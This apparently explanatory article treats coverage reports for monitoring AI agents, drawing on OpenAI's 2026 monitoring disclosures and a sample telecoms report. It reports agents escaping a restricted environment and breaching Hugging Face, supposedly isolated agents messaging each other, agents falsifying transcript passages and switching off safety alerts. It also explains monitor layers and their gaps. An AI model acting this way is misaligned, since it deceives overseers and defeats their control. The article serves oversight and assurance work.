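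Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives the extent of the requirement that month. In October the company published OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, summarises. A further update followed in November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The stated extent changed as follows:

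| Month | What OpenAI says it monitors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August | All reinforcement-learning training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools | Help Net Security |
| October | Every reinforcement-learning run, test and tool environment for models at least as capable as Astra, most workloads of models that it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of its coding agent Codex | Diario TI |
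| November | Most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments with tools | OpenAI |

These statements show where monitors are running. They can't be turned into one percentage, because "most" is not a number and the categories differ from month to month. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the August announcement gave the computing used for monitoring as about 20 per cent of the computing monitored, but not as a share of all computing.

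Even a complete list of monitored workloads would not give the share of requirements that the monitors can decide. Suppose a developer has ten workloads and five requirements that apply to each:

| Monitor | Workloads monitored | Requirements decided there | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every workload but can decide only two requirements | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 20 of 50 |
| Reads one workload and can decide every requirement | 1 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 50 |

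The first monitor justifies the statement "we monitor all workloads", although 60 per cent of the combinations of workload and requirement remain uncovered. A useful report would list, for each kind of workload, the requirements and each requirement's class.

To test whether its monitors detect violations, OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from July with its newer monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In September the monitors flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes. Diario TI points out that OpenAI carried out the replay itself and has published no independent validation. The replay also used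 an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail, so it provides little evidence about whether the monitors would detect new kinds of violations.

The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring consists of small programs that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that this layer doesn't flag to the next layer for review. This routine check may eventually provide better evidence, because the sample can be used to estimate how much the first layer misses.

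For example, if the first layer catches 540 real violations and the reviewers find three more in the 5 per cent sample, the first layer has probably missed about 3 / 0.05 = 60. Its detection probability is then 540 / 600, or 90 per cent. With only three violations in the sample, the true number of misses could plausibly be from about 12 to 175, so the detection probability could be between 76 and 98 per cent. The estimate leaves out violations that the reviewers also fail to recognise. It doesn't apply to the most advanced training runs or to internal Codex use, because these skip the first layer.

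OpenAI has also moved towards assurance cases. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. An argument for continuing a training run would therefore need further claims about users and their surroundings before it could support a release.

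### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In the July incident, agents also violated a requirement that concerns many agents at once, which could read "No agent in this test communicates with another." Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined OpenAI's records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other.

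A monitor that reads one agent's transcript can detect a violation if the transcript shows that agent receiving a message. But it isn't qualified for this requirement, because agents whose transcripts it doesn't read may be communicating.

Wijk and colleagues had much more evidence. They had a collection of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but were missing a small fraction of the relevant communication and activity. They could still show that agents had communicated, since one message is enough to prove that. But if a week's records had the same gap and contained no messages, nobody could have used them to prove that the agents were isolated. Agents had falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, all on a small scale. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as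 often unreliable.

Assigning monitors to requirements was a separate problem. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running during these tests. According to The Next Web, OpenAI connected the June security alert with agents using an improvised message board, so the security tool that raised it had picked up a trace of the same kind of activity. A coverage report that listed isolation as a requirement would have had to name the monitor responsible for it or show that there was none.

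### A one-page report

Because assurance cases are often very long, Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to add a short "sentencing statement". It tells the people who deploy a system why it is safe, how far to trust that conclusion and under what conditions to use the system. A coverage report can serve a similar purpose. The example below uses the invented team with 20 requirements and gives it the phone company's agents to monitor:

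| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agents may change customer accounts without human approval |
| Counts by class | Singly covered 7, redundantly covered 5, unassigned 2, split 3, unmonitorable 1, unobservable 2 |
| Unobservable | No agent restores a line whose contract has actually ended; every caller is the account holder |
| Unmonitorable | Every complaint eventually gets a reply |
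| Split | The agents' combined refunds to a customer stay under $500 a month; no two agents change an account at once; no agent contradicts what another has promised |
| Unassigned | No agent reads out a full card number; every refund has a reason on file |
| Single points of dependence | One monitor checks 4 requirements alone, and its failure would reduce coverage from 12 to 8 of 20; three monitors share a computer, and its failure would reduce coverage to 7 of 20 |
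| Measured detection | 50 injected violations of each covered requirement, none missed; miss rates at most 10.4% for all 12 together, with 95% confidence; false alarms on 6 of 300 normal runs |
| Who sees what | The logs contain every tool call; nobody can edit them; all monitors use the same clock |
| Recount | After any change to the agents, monitors, logs or requirements, after any incident, and every three months |

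Before launch, the company can assign monitors to the two unassigned requirements, connect the monitors for the three split ones, and add a deadline to the complaints rule. For the unobservable requirements, it could get better information, such as through a direct link to the contract system, or keep human approval for restoring lines. That approval helps only if the approver can find out what the monitors can't. The coverage report should list each remaining gap with the name of whoever accepts it.

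The deployment decision can differ by activity. The agents might answer billing questions unsupervised while a person still approves every refund. The report would then need separate counts for the two activities, because different requirements apply. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) similarly advises policy makers to concentrate on the deployed system and its setting, not only the AI model.

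The assumptions about what each monitor observes also need testing. The telecoms team could compare the logs with a separate record of tool calls on a sample of days. If some calls are missing from the logs, a requirement that seemed decidable may be unobservable, and the counts would have to change.

Recounts matter because a coverage report can become wrong even if the list of requirements stays the same. OpenAI's August report warns that several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap, and it recommends continuous testing. The monitored agents may also make such changes. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks.

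Coverage should be recounted when the model changes, even if the tools, logs and monitors are unchanged. InfoCom reports that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable, and that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first shared capability threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models. The phone company's 50 injected violations per requirement are evidence of how well the monitors performed with the old agents. A more capable agent may break the same requirements in ways those tests didn't include, so the phone company would have to measure detection again before relying on the old figures.
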